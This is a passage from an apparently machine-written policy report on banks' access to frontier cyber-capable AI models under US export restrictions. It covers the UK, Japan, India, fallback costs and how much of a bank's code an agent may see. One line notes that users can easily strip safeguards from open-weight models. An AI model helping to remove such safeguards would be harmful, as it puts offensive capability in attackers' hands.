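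Others raised security concerns. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that lobbyists urged the government to treat open models as a threat. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, one speaker warned that the risks could become significant once open models reached the level of Mythos, because users can easily remove the safeguards. CFR also stressed that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open weights as such. Woodward and Rogoyski write that OpenAI and Anthropic were making representations about Chinese open models that week. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios he had not discussed a ban with the administration.

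Opponents of limits on publication organised quickly. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked for safeguards based on a model's capabilities and users instead. It accepted stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary operates remotely, but not for published weights running on American machines. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Both sides had money at stake. Among the supporters of open models, Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, and Meta and Mistral publish them.

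Restricting a model after its release would do very little about attackers, who would keep their copies while law-abiding banks deleted theirs. It might deter copying, or slow Moonshot's next release by cutting the company off from American technology. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, American or Chinese, and making access to the US market depend on the result. That is fairer, but it would also do little about attackers if the developer had already published the weights. The security case for restrictions has become stronger since July, when K3 was well behind the closed models, because K3.1 Pro has reached the level that worried the CFR speaker.

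The administration has so far held back from restricting Chinese models. After protests from Silicon Valley, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. The government's August framework for reviewing models before release does not restrict open models after release, but a source told Axios that restrictions on Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). China may also cut off the supply. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

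None of these measures would disable a copy on a bank's own machines, but US sanctions on Moonshot could stop the bank from using it. Any bank that handles dollar payments has a lot to lose from a sanctions breach, and a cautious legal department in Frankfurt might order the model's removal even if the law didn't clearly require it. A bank that plans to rely on Kimi should therefore also test an open model from somewhere else.

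### Nineteen days without the hosted model

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback, and to practise switching between them. For a bank, a second country would mean China, and sending source code to a hosted Chinese service is much harder to justify than running a downloaded copy of a Chinese model. Realistically, a bank can add a second US supplier, an open-weight model, or both.

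The workloads in this example are invented. A bank uses a hosted model to check every software change before installation, and loses access to it for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was off in June. Thirteen of those are working days, and engineers submit 40 changes on each. Without a model, four engineers can check 20 changes a day by hand, but they have to stop their usual work of installing 25 fixes a week. Once the hosted model is back, the bank can check 60 changes a day, so any backlog shrinks by 20 a day.

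Without a substitute, the bank has a backlog of 260 changes (20 × 13) when the model becomes available again, and needs another 13 working days to clear it. It has also postponed 65 fixes.

With a second supplier, the bank loses one day to switching and catches up the next. It pays only one supplier at a time for tokens, so the main cost is keeping its harness working with both models. At half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, that comes to $100,000 a year. If the bank needs a model with reduced safeguards, it must have the second supplier's approval before the outage begins.

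To run a model the size of Kimi K3, the bank needs its own chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64, which would cost $1.9–3.2 million at $30,000–50,000 each, or about $480,000–800,000 a year over four years. Electricity might add $130,000 a year and two engineers $400,000. Suppose the bank loses the first day to switching, then gets through 36 changes a day because the model is good enough to check them but raises more false alarms. The bank ends with 68 changes waiting (20 + 12 × 4) and clears them in four days.

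| Arrangement | Changes waiting after 19 days | Extra cost a year | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 260, plus 65 late fixes | None | Any loss of the model |
| Second US supplier | None | $100,000 | An order that covers both suppliers |
| Tested open-weight model | 68 | $1.0–1.3 million | Work that needs a frontier model; sanctions on the developer; replacement chips |

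For an outage like the one in June, the second supplier is better and far cheaper than an open-weight model. OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale throughout. The open-weight model becomes worth its price if both suppliers become unavailable at the same time, or if the loss lasts. After six months (about 130 working days) without any hosted model, the bank checking by hand would have 2,600 changes waiting, compared with 536 for the bank with its own model.

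A smaller model costs less to run, but the saving is smaller than its size suggests because the bank still needs the two engineers. Running Large 4 on 16 chips would cost roughly $550,000–630,000 a year. Several small banks could share one installation. Renting Kimi from an American cloud company would be cheaper still, but one measure discussed in Washington was a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

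The bank has to buy the chips and test the model in advance. A bank that had saved the weights but owned no suitable machines would probably still be waiting for delivery when the 19 days ended. In some countries, a bank that wants its own machines to avoid depending on the US may also need US permission to get the chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies with US headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

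If the bank also used the hosted model to prove that flaws were exploitable, it may need human testers for that work until access is restored. It should ask testing firms in advance which models they use, because a firm that relies on the same model will have lost access too.

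## The United Kingdom: foreign models, domestic testing

The UK government tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced it. In July, the head of one of Britain's largest banks said the big British lenders still had no idea when they would get the model. Britain has a public body, the AI Security Institute, that tests frontier models, but British banks buy the strongest models from American companies, and the US government can delay the sale.

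### When British banks got Mythos

On 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would have Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). O'Donoghue reported in *UK banks seek access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks asking for it.

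Six weeks later, UK banks still had no access to Mythos. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that access seemed "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to Milliken, in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Bailey could not explain why the process differed between AI companies. If he was right about the cause, the US government could delay access for an ally's banks two weeks before it issued any export order.

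OpenAI filled part of the gap in early June by offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major UK banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, according to Kleinman's *UK banks blocked from cyber AI tool Mythos get offer*. NatWest and Santander already had it under existing agreements. Anthropic's representative told Kleinman that Mythos was in a tier above OpenAI's model and needed more caution, but the AI Security Institute had found the two about equally good at its tasks. These banks were therefore better off than the headlines about Mythos suggested, provided they had the staff to use OpenAI's model.

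Most British banks had never had Mythos 5, which the US order of 12 June took away from everyone, but they did lose Fable 5 until 1 July. Ingham (2026) reports in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that the prime minister's office lobbied the White House for a British exemption. A day later, US officials were signalling that there was "zero chance" of one, according to Koopman (2026) in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

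The latest public account of British access dates from 14 July, when Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and one of the government's two "AI champions" for financial services, said very few banks in Britain had received Mythos. She said these were mainly the UK operations of US lenders, but did not name them (Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Anthropic had by then begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States, but none of the big British banks appears to have announced whether or when it received the model.

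The wait can also start again with each new version. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, it supplied the model only to US organisations, so a British bank that had just obtained Mythos 5 was a version behind. Since October, British banks have been able to apply to Anthropic directly.

### Who is responsible for what

In June Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked the Bank of England which part of the system was leading on AI and cybersecurity in finance. Bailey (2026) replied on 9 July that this was "inherently a shared responsibility".

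| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models and advises the government on what they can do |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Provides threat intelligence, technical advice and national coordination |
| Bank of England, including its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and market infrastructure, and monitors risks to the whole system |
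| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, including many firms outside the PRA's remit |
| Treasury | Leads for the government on the financial sector's resilience |
| Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) | Coordinates the industry's preparations and writes guidance; the Bank and the trade body UK Finance chair it jointly |

CMORG brought the firms, the authorities, the NCSC and the institute together in May and published guidance on frontier AI in June. But none of these bodies is responsible for obtaining a model for a bank, or has the power to do so. When access failed in June, the prime minister's office raised the problem directly with the White House.

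### What early testing gives the government

Officials can learn from the institute's tests what attackers may soon be able to do. In July the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, relied on the tests to conclude that the latest models could carry out multi-step attacks with little human help. The results can also help a bank that can't get Mythos 5 choose a fallback, such as the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

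In April the government could test Mythos, but its banks could not buy it. Officials could warn a bank that a model like Mythos might find flaws in its payment software. They could not say which flaws, because the institute did not have the bank's code, and the bank could not use the model to search for them itself.

Early testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute's testing, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test OpenAI's Astra model that week. The UK government's Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

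In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He did not name the models, so it isn't clear whether they included Mythos 5.1. His mention of the US government suggests that Washington may now influence which models Britain can test, as well as which its banks can buy. Developers still have a reason to cooperate, because a good result from an independent tester is more credible than their own claims. The institute is also getting an extra £120 million, which will pay for more tests but does not oblige any company to take part.

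### Advice from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury

On 15 May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They judged that current models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's abilities in cybersecurity, and worked faster and more cheaply. They wanted boards to understand the risk and account for it in spending decisions, especially on old systems that their makers no longer support. They said firms should be able to fix more flaws more often, keep track of open-source and suppliers' software, limit what an intruder can reach, and recover quickly. The authorities also suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences and check whether they had suitable insurance.

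Much of this matches what the ECB asked of euro-area banks in July, but the British authorities set no deadline and said they were not introducing new expectations.

Bailey was more cautious about the models' abilities in his letter to Hillier. He wrote that success in simulated networks did not show that a model could reliably attack well-defended real targets, and that the best models still struggled to work persistently and without detection. But he warned that further progress could quickly reduce some of these limits. When two OpenAI models got through the institute's hardened test network in December, the NCSC responded with advice to all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

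According to Bailey, frontier AI could cause a systemic problem even if nobody used it to attack. Banks and their suppliers would have to install far more patches, far more quickly, and would make more mistakes. For instance, if twenty banks rushed to install the same faulty patch in their payment systems in the same week, customers of all twenty could lose service at once.

UK Finance's (2026) summary of the Bank's July Financial Stability Report cites figures from Anthropic, which had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%. Some of the undisclosed candidates may be false alarms, but the real ones would mean more patches for banks to install. In May the security company Palo Alto Networks listed 26 vulnerabilities in its monthly update, which usually has fewer than five. The Financial Policy Committee also pointed out that a supplier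 might shut down a shared service as a precaution, which would disrupt every firm that used it.

The most practical ideas in the governor's letter concern recovery. The Bank is considering whether firms should be able to do a "bare metal rebuild", reinstalling a system from scratch on clean machines isolated from the compromised network. Another option is a stand-in facility, a separate system that provides a minimum service while the main one is down. It might, for example, process wages and card payments but not new loans. Both would help whichever model an attacker used, and a bank would not need Mythos to build them. They would be expensive, and so far the Bank has not required either.

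The Bank also plans to focus its tests of the sector more on attacks that hit several firms at once, and to consult on new rules for managing cyber risk. Bailey declined to disclose what supervisors had learned about individual firms, so it is harder to say how well prepared British banks are now.

Bailey accepted that some restriction of access was "an important component of managing the risks" and called for more international cooperation. These positions are compatible if developers select customers for their trustworthiness, but under the US order in June the criterion was nationality.

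### The Bank's forum for large institutions

In July the Bank of England set up a forum where large institutions can share how they use frontier AI for cyber defence. According to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), it is for systemically important deposit-takers and market infrastructures, such as payment systems, in UK-headquartered groups. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part.

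The forum therefore excludes smaller banks and building societies, as well as the UK arms of foreign groups, however large. The Bank has in effect left out some of the institutions with the most experience to share. Most of the few banks in Britain that had Mythos in mid-July were UK arms of foreign groups. Santander had GPT-5.5-Cyber before Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide did, but its UK bank would not qualify because the group has its headquarters in Spain.

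Keeping such a forum small makes sense, because banks are more likely to talk openly about unrepaired flaws when few people are in the room. But where members are headquartered has little to do with that, and the Bank does not explain why it restricts membership on that basis. It publishes articles on the forum's main themes for everyone else. These can pass on general lessons about method, but not a warning about a particular unpatched flaw.

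### The FCA's review of firms

On 2 September the FCA published a review of how financial firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier AI with cyber capabilities. It wanted small and medium-sized firms in particular to learn from the others. The FCA says it collected the observations by "engaging with firms", but does not say how many firms, how it chose them, or whether it interviewed them or inspected their systems. It names no models and gives no figures for flaws found, repair times or costs. The review therefore shows what kinds of problem some firms reported, but not how common the problems are.

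The firms were using AI to find vulnerabilities, check whether they were real and decide which to repair first. Some had started with a few targeted uses to find out where their procedures would fail. They learned where checking stalled, who was responsible for each repair, and whether their rules for changing software could handle more findings.

The FCA calls firms' organisational readiness "the primary challenge". Models produced many findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm or act on. Even after experts rejected a substantial proportion, enough real flaws remained to strain the engineers who had to fix them. People at large US banks gave similar accounts of their own repair work, although these are also largely anonymous or general.

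Several firms had started to rank flaws by how much disruption a whole route of attack would cause, because models can combine minor flaws into a serious attack. A minor flaw on a server that leads to the payment system might rank above a severe one on an isolated test machine. To rank flaws this way, a firm has to know how its systems connect, and some were discovering that they didn't know this well enough.

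Firms also told the FCA that the value they got depended less on the model than on the harness around it. The British government's own trial supported this. But few banks in Britain had Mythos at the time, and the FCA does not report that any firm had compared it with a weaker model on the same code. The finding is therefore good evidence that a good model achieves little with a poor harness, but much weaker evidence that a bank with a good harness would gain little from a better model.

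The review treats suppliers mainly as companies whose software may contain flaws. Some firms were asking their suppliers whether they used AI to look for vulnerabilities, how they would tell customers about them and how fast they could fix them. The FCA suggests that other firms do the same. The review does not discuss what a firm should do if a developer withdraws the AI model the firm uses, although this had happened less than three months earlier. The Bank published an article on harnesses the same day that touches on this problem. According to the law firm TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, the article suggests that a modular design can make it easier to replace one model with another.

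### Critical third parties

British financial firms are responsible for managing their own suppliers. Since 2025 the UK has also had a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can then demand information from a designated company, investigate it, and make and enforce rules for it. Their oversight covers only the company's services that the financial system depends on.

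The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They are the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the FCA's list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do sell access to AI models through their clouds, but it isn't clear that regulators would count this among the services they oversee.

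In January the Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds and the government's other AI champion, also suggested in July that Britain could bring AI companies into the regime. The Financial Policy Committee already considers frontier AI providers a possible source of disruption to many firms at once. The law does not limit the number of designations, so the Treasury could add a developer later.

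If it had designated Anthropic before June, regulators could have required the company to plan for a sudden withdrawal of its models and to tell British firms quickly what would stop working. That would have helped a bank that relied on Fable 5. But Anthropic would still have obeyed the US order, and the regulators could not have made it sell Mythos to Barclays.

The criterion for designation also makes the regime poorly suited to banks that can't get a model at all. The Treasury has to consider how much damage the loss of a service would do, which doesn't include harm to banks that never had the service. A developer is likely to qualify only after many British firms have come to depend on it.

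### Cyber Shield

The government's longer-term plan, Cyber Shield, would use AI agents to defend the country. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, outlined it in April. In May Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, described a blueprint for a system that would be operational within five years and cover financial services, energy, water, healthcare and transport, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

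The NCSC published more detail on 7 July and asked for partners. Conventus Law describes a plan in which "red" agents would look for ways to attack a system and "blue" agents would defend it. The agents would start by finding flaws and threats, and only later move towards repairing flaws automatically. The NCSC also wants a common set of approved AI tools that organisations across the country could adopt, and wants them to share more of what they find, according to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*.

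Money followed in October, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Part of the plan | Money | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund for UK companies | Funding announced |
| "Regulatory sandbox" for trying out security agents under supervision | Part of the £60 million | The government is still working out what it would cover |
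| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which would use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the economy | £70 million | Funding announced |
| Automatic repair | No separate sum | Later aim |

The Treasury did not say when it would deploy the tools or how far they would act without human oversight (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The missing detail on oversight matters more to a bank. It could welcome an agent that reports a flaw in its payment system, but letting the agent change the system unsupervised would be a serious risk.

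Two government pilots are the closest thing to a working version. By October they had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. They covered government systems, so they show little about how well the same tools would work in a bank.

The government calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability but has not said whose models it will use. In July it appealed for partners, including frontier AI developers, most of which are American. Britain could run the agents, hold the data and set the rules itself while renting the model. Another order like the one in June could then stop the agents, unless the NCSC had an open-weight replacement ready. The £60 million budget would be enough to run existing models on British machines but is far too small to train a frontier model.

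In the same announcement, Narayan said Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The package also includes a new laboratory for biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. So the government is trying to depend less on American developers in some areas while accepting more dependence in others.

Rees argued in July that Britain should build its own models and infrastructure and, in the meantime, develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. "We don't have two years here," Rees told Seers. On GCHQ's timetable, Cyber Shield could take until 2031, which is too late to help British banks with the flaws that models can already find.

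## Japan and India: negotiating access and funding domestic models

On 2 June 2026, Japan's government and some of its banks gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, after the Japanese finance ministry had negotiated with the US Treasury. Euro-area banks still had no access a month later, although officials there had been asking since April. Japan lost its access under the US export order of 12 June, by which time its banks may barely have started using the model. India joined Project Glasswing in the same expansion, but that alone shows little about its banks.

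### Three weeks from meeting to access

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, is also the minister in charge of its bank supervisor, the Financial Services Agency (FSA). On 24 April she met the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the three "megabanks", MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho. She told them that AI-related attacks were "a threat that is already upon us", according to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

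US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had called American bank chiefs together over Mythos in April, visited Tokyo on 12 May. He met officials from the megabanks, and the US side signalled that it would look favourably on their request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Financial Services Agency's transcript shows that Katayama said ten days later that Bessent had promised her access within about two weeks. The banks still had to pass security vetting and sign contracts with Anthropic, according to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*.

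When the banks gained access, Katayama would not name them because their contracts with Anthropic were private. She said the discussions had mainly concerned the three megabanks and that the government had paid nothing. According to the Financial Services Agency, she had argued to the Americans that finance can't function without cross-border business and that Japan and the United States exchange a very large volume of instant transactions. A weakness in a Japanese bank could therefore cause problems in the United States.

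Japan also had a simpler negotiation than Europe. One minister spoke for the finance ministry and the bank supervisor, and she dealt directly with a US official who was already worried about banks. In Europe, the Commission, the ECB and several national governments were all pressing for access.

The megabanks did not depend on Anthropic alone. According to the Financial Services Agency, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Katayama on 29 May that the company would give certain Japanese institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, in coordination with the US government.

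### What the June order interrupted

On 16 June, four days after the export order, Katayama said Japan was still setting up an environment for testing Mythos, so a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue". Having access to Mythos did not mean the banks could use it, partly because outside technology companies had written much of their code and engineers from those companies needed to take part too.

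She was more worried that the brief release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had helped attackers. Japan had asked Washington about this but had not received an official explanation, according to the Financial Services Agency. She wanted the United States to treat Japan at least as well as any other country when it decided what to disclose.

On 24 June she said that Mythos was "currently suspended" and that Bessent expected it to return soon. She did not specify the version, but if she meant Mythos Preview, Japan had lost access to a model that was not named in the order and that some American organisations were still using. Either way, one US department had promised the access and another had issued the order that interrupted it, so a bank that obtains a model through a supportive department still depends on the rest of the US government.

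By then the megabanks had two other suppliers. The table gives the position that Katayama described on 24 June.

| Supplier | Product | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos | Suspended, with an early return expected |
| OpenAI | Cyber model promised in May | Already in use or available to certain institutions |
| Google | CodeMender, which finds flaws and writes patches | Newly available to the three megabanks |

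CodeMender could help with repair, which takes banks longer than finding flaws. Katayama also liked Google's terms. Google runs data centres in Japan, so banks would not have to send source code abroad, and it promised not to store their data or train on it. According to the Financial Services Agency, she said some other developers' terms allowed temporary storage.

Keeping the code in Japan reduces the risk of exposing it, but would not protect a bank from an order like the one in June, which covered foreign nationals wherever they were. Google is an American company, so a Japanese bank using CodeMender in a Tokyo data centre would have lost access to it if the Commerce Department had sent Google the same letter. Having three suppliers protects the bank when an order names only one of them, as the June order did.

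### When to switch off a bank

On 22 May the FSA and the Bank of Japan asked financial institutions to take nine short-term measures, with a guideline of about one month. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) calls this an emergency directive, but the official text is worded as a request. The ECB's stricter letter of July gave banks until the end of October to submit a plan.

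Much of the advice in the Financial Services Agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) is familiar: put senior executives in charge, identify the most important systems, close unnecessary connections and install overdue patches. The agency is more specific about the technology companies that maintain banks' systems. It asks banks to check that their contracts with these companies cover patching at night and on holidays, and that the companies could cope if many customers needed patches at once.

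A supplier might promise each of ten banks that it will install up to 20 urgent patches a week, but have only enough staff to install 60 a week in total. If all ten banks need 20 patches in the same week, the supplier will take more than three weeks to install all 200. A bank can't discover this from its own contract, so it has to ask the supplier about its total capacity. The FSA also wants banks to decide beforehand which repairs they would delay in such a week.

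The request accepts that banks may have to test patches less thoroughly to install them faster, and warns executives that this may cause more system failures. If a bank can't patch in time, it can use a "virtual patch", a filter in front of the vulnerable system to block traffic that would exploit the flaw. This gives the bank more time, but an attacker may find a variation of the attack that the filter doesn't block, or a route around it.

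The most drastic measure is for a bank to suspend its own service to prevent an attack. The FSA asks banks to set criteria and procedures for this in advance. Suppose a bank learns on a Friday evening of a serious flaw in its online banking login, and testing the patch will take until Monday. It can stay open and risk an attack, install the patch untested and risk an outage, or suspend online banking for the weekend. Suspending the service is much easier if the bank has already decided who may order it, how customers will get cash and what to tell them.

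In June the chair of Japan's banking lobby said that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). By September, people working in banks' cyber defence were saying that a deliberate shutdown could come at any time, according to 北山 (2026), *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣*, in the business magazine Toyo Keizai. The article attributes the pressure to a surge in published vulnerabilities since Mythos appeared. These warnings don't show how many shutdowns, if any, have taken place.

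The FSA tempered its request by citing the UK AI Security Institute's finding that nobody had yet shown frontier models could break into well-defended systems. That was a fair summary in May, but the institute's December results on a hardened network make it less reassuring.

### Domestic models and what they are for

Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing for domestic AI developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme, and the technology companies NTT and NEC have built Japanese-language models. But a model's skill in Japanese is not evidence that it can find flaws in payment software. Woodward and Rogoyski count no Japanese or Indian models among the 50 top-ranked, so both countries' models are probably some way behind the leading models in general ability.

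Japanese banks are investing in domestic AI, but for purposes other than cyber defence. In November MUFG's main bank signed a partnership with the Matsuo Institute and the developer Third Intelligence, in which it had agreed to invest in 2025. The partners want to improve financial services and help Japan's AI industry grow, according to Gehrke (2026), in *MUFG Forges Comprehensive AI Alliance with Matsuo Institute and Third Intelligence*. This could eventually give MUFG more choice of suppliers, but it is not a substitute for Mythos.

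Other projects combine Japanese companies with American models. NEC has its own model but is working with Anthropic and eight financial institutions on AI for financial services, according to Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative*. Katayama also mentioned a project in which Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, would work with OpenAI to develop defensive AI in Japan. This project is the closest of these to what banks need, but if OpenAI supplies the model and keeps control of it, an export order could stop the Japanese product as well.

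India has also spent public money on computing. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, part of which subsidises developers' use of advanced chips. In 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model from scratch. The mission's budget is only slightly more than one frontier training run may cost in 2027, and it must also pay for educating people and supporting start-ups, among other things. The programme relies heavily on chips from American designers such as Nvidia, so if Washington tightened its export rules, India would need US permission to buy replacements.

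India has good reason to build a domestic model that serves people in Hindi, Tamil and its many other languages, but this has little to do with whether the model can defend a bank. An Indian bank that wanted protection against losing access to a US model could run an existing open-weight model on the country's subsidised chips, if the subsidy programme allowed banks to use them. This would protect the bank sooner than waiting for a domestic model.

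India's inclusion in Project Glasswing is also weak evidence that its banks have access. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the Financial Times, list India among the countries in the June expansion, but Anthropic did not name the new members. An Indian member could be a bank, a power company or a software supplier.

### Supervisors and "sovereign access risks"

Most financial authorities have responded to frontier AI much as Japan's did. Crisanto and colleagues reviewed responses in 11 jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that supports supervisors, and found authorities tightening existing rules on cyber risk and resilience instead of writing new ones for AI. Germany's supervisor created a team for short, targeted inspections. Hong Kong told banks to review their defences, assuming attacks would come at machine speed. Singapore's central bank set up a task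 force with the banks to share what they learned.

A good argument for this approach is that a bank needs an inventory, fast patching and working backups whichever model an attacker uses, and a rule about Mythos would have gone out of date within months. Existing rules also require banks to plan for losing an important supplier.

But they don't fully cover the "sovereign access risks" that Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), raised in a speech on 24 June, while the US order was in force. APRA was concerned that a government's decision about an AI company could disrupt critical work at banks in another country. Having a reliable supplier doesn't prevent this, as the June order had just shown.

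Crisanto and colleagues recommend mapping critical suppliers, testing with them, securing contractual rights to information and preparing credible plans for leaving them. These measures could help a bank that loses access to a model, but not a bank that never had it. Japan got access through its finance ministry, outside the rules that supervisors apply to banks.

APRA has also asked organisations with early access to share defensive lessons and information about vulnerabilities with others. In Japan, this could happen through the working group on AI threats led by Mizuho's information security chief. Okasaka reported for Reuters that the group brought together 36 organisations, from megabanks to internet banks, with the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller Japanese banks could therefore learn from the megabanks' work.

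### Countries with fewer resources

South Africa is the only emerging economy among the 11 jurisdictions in the survey, which does not include India. The survey's conclusion that authorities are converging therefore applies mainly to rich countries and financial centres. Supervisors there can tell banks to patch faster because many banks have engineers who can do it.

In a June paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that emerging and developing economies rely on much the same digital infrastructure as rich ones, but have less money for cyber defence, fewer specialist supervisors and less access to frontier tools. A patch that protects a large bank in Tokyo can temporarily put a small bank elsewhere at greater risk, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the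 patch before the small bank installs it.

Banks in these countries also buy more custom-made software from small suppliers, which may be slow to fix it. Adrian and colleagues suggest that AI is less effective against such systems, but they also warn that it can find flaws in specialised programs written in languages few human attackers know. These claims could both be true, for instance if a model can analyse unusual code well once it has a copy but struggles to attack the system from outside. The paper has no measurements that would settle the question, so a bank would be unwise to rely on obscure software for protection.

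Adrian and colleagues fear that these differences could split the global financial system, for example if international banks became reluctant to connect to institutions they considered insecure. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, as saying that uneven laws and cyber capabilities can help risks spread across borders.

The help the IMF proposes is mostly training, practical guidance and supervision suited to a country's means. This would not give banks in poorer countries a frontier model, and the paper warns that access to the best defensive tools may remain concentrated in a few places. But most of these banks would probably gain more at first from people who can install patches and restore systems.

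## Giving an AI system access to a bank's code

A bank that has obtained a model has to decide how much of its code the model can see and what the model is allowed to do. To find flaws in a payment system, the model needs details of how the system works, which the bank normally guards closely. An agent that can also change the code may repair a flaw in minutes, but it can break the system just as quickly.

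The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article on harness engineering published on 2 September, gives the most detailed official account of these choices. The harness includes the tools, workflows and checks around a model, and the Bank also counts the data the model receives and the environment it runs in. The article summarises discussions in the Bank's forum for large institutions and contains no measurements. It sets no supervisory expectations and recommends no particular design, but the law firm TLT thinks that the article, together with the FCA's review from the same day, shows where expectations are heading.

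### One scan of a payment system

Suppose a bank wants to scan the program its customers use to approve transfers. The program contains an error, unknown to the bank, that lets one customer approve another's payment. The table gives a cautious set of permissions for the scan.

| Step | Who can see what | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the code | The security team sees everything; the model's developer sees nothing | Nothing |
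| Sending it | Whoever runs the model receives the chosen files | Read the files |
| Running the agent | The agent sees the files and a test copy of the system | Run scanners and attack the test copy |
| Listing the findings | A few engineers, and the developer while it keeps the output | Add to a restricted list |
| Validation | Security engineers and the payment program's owners | Repeat an attack when an engineer asks |
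| Proposing a patch | The engineers who review changes | Edit a separate copy of the code |
| Testing | The testing team | Run the tests, but not change them |
| Release | The operations team | Nothing |

The bank first decides what to give the model. If it sends the transfer program without the separate login service, the model may report that dozens of checks are missing when the login service performs them. The Bank of England says a model's results depend heavily on context such as source code, lists of systems and the design of the bank's defences. The same material would save an attacker weeks of work. The Bank of England suggests defining which code repositories, systems and kinds of data are in scope, restricted or excluded. In this case the bank includes the login service but leaves out its own fraud-detection rules, which a thief could use to stay below the alarm thresholds. It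 also removes any passwords and keys that programmers have left in the files by mistake.

The bank then needs a harness, and the Bank of England found no single type that does everything. A supplier's harness may fit the model well, but the bank may not be able to see how the harness reaches its conclusions or adapt it to unusual systems. An internal or open-source harness is easier to inspect and change, but the bank's engineers have to document and maintain it. The Bank of England lists open-source work by several companies, including Visa and the security firm XBow, and cautions that promising technology may not yet be reliable enough for a large organisation.

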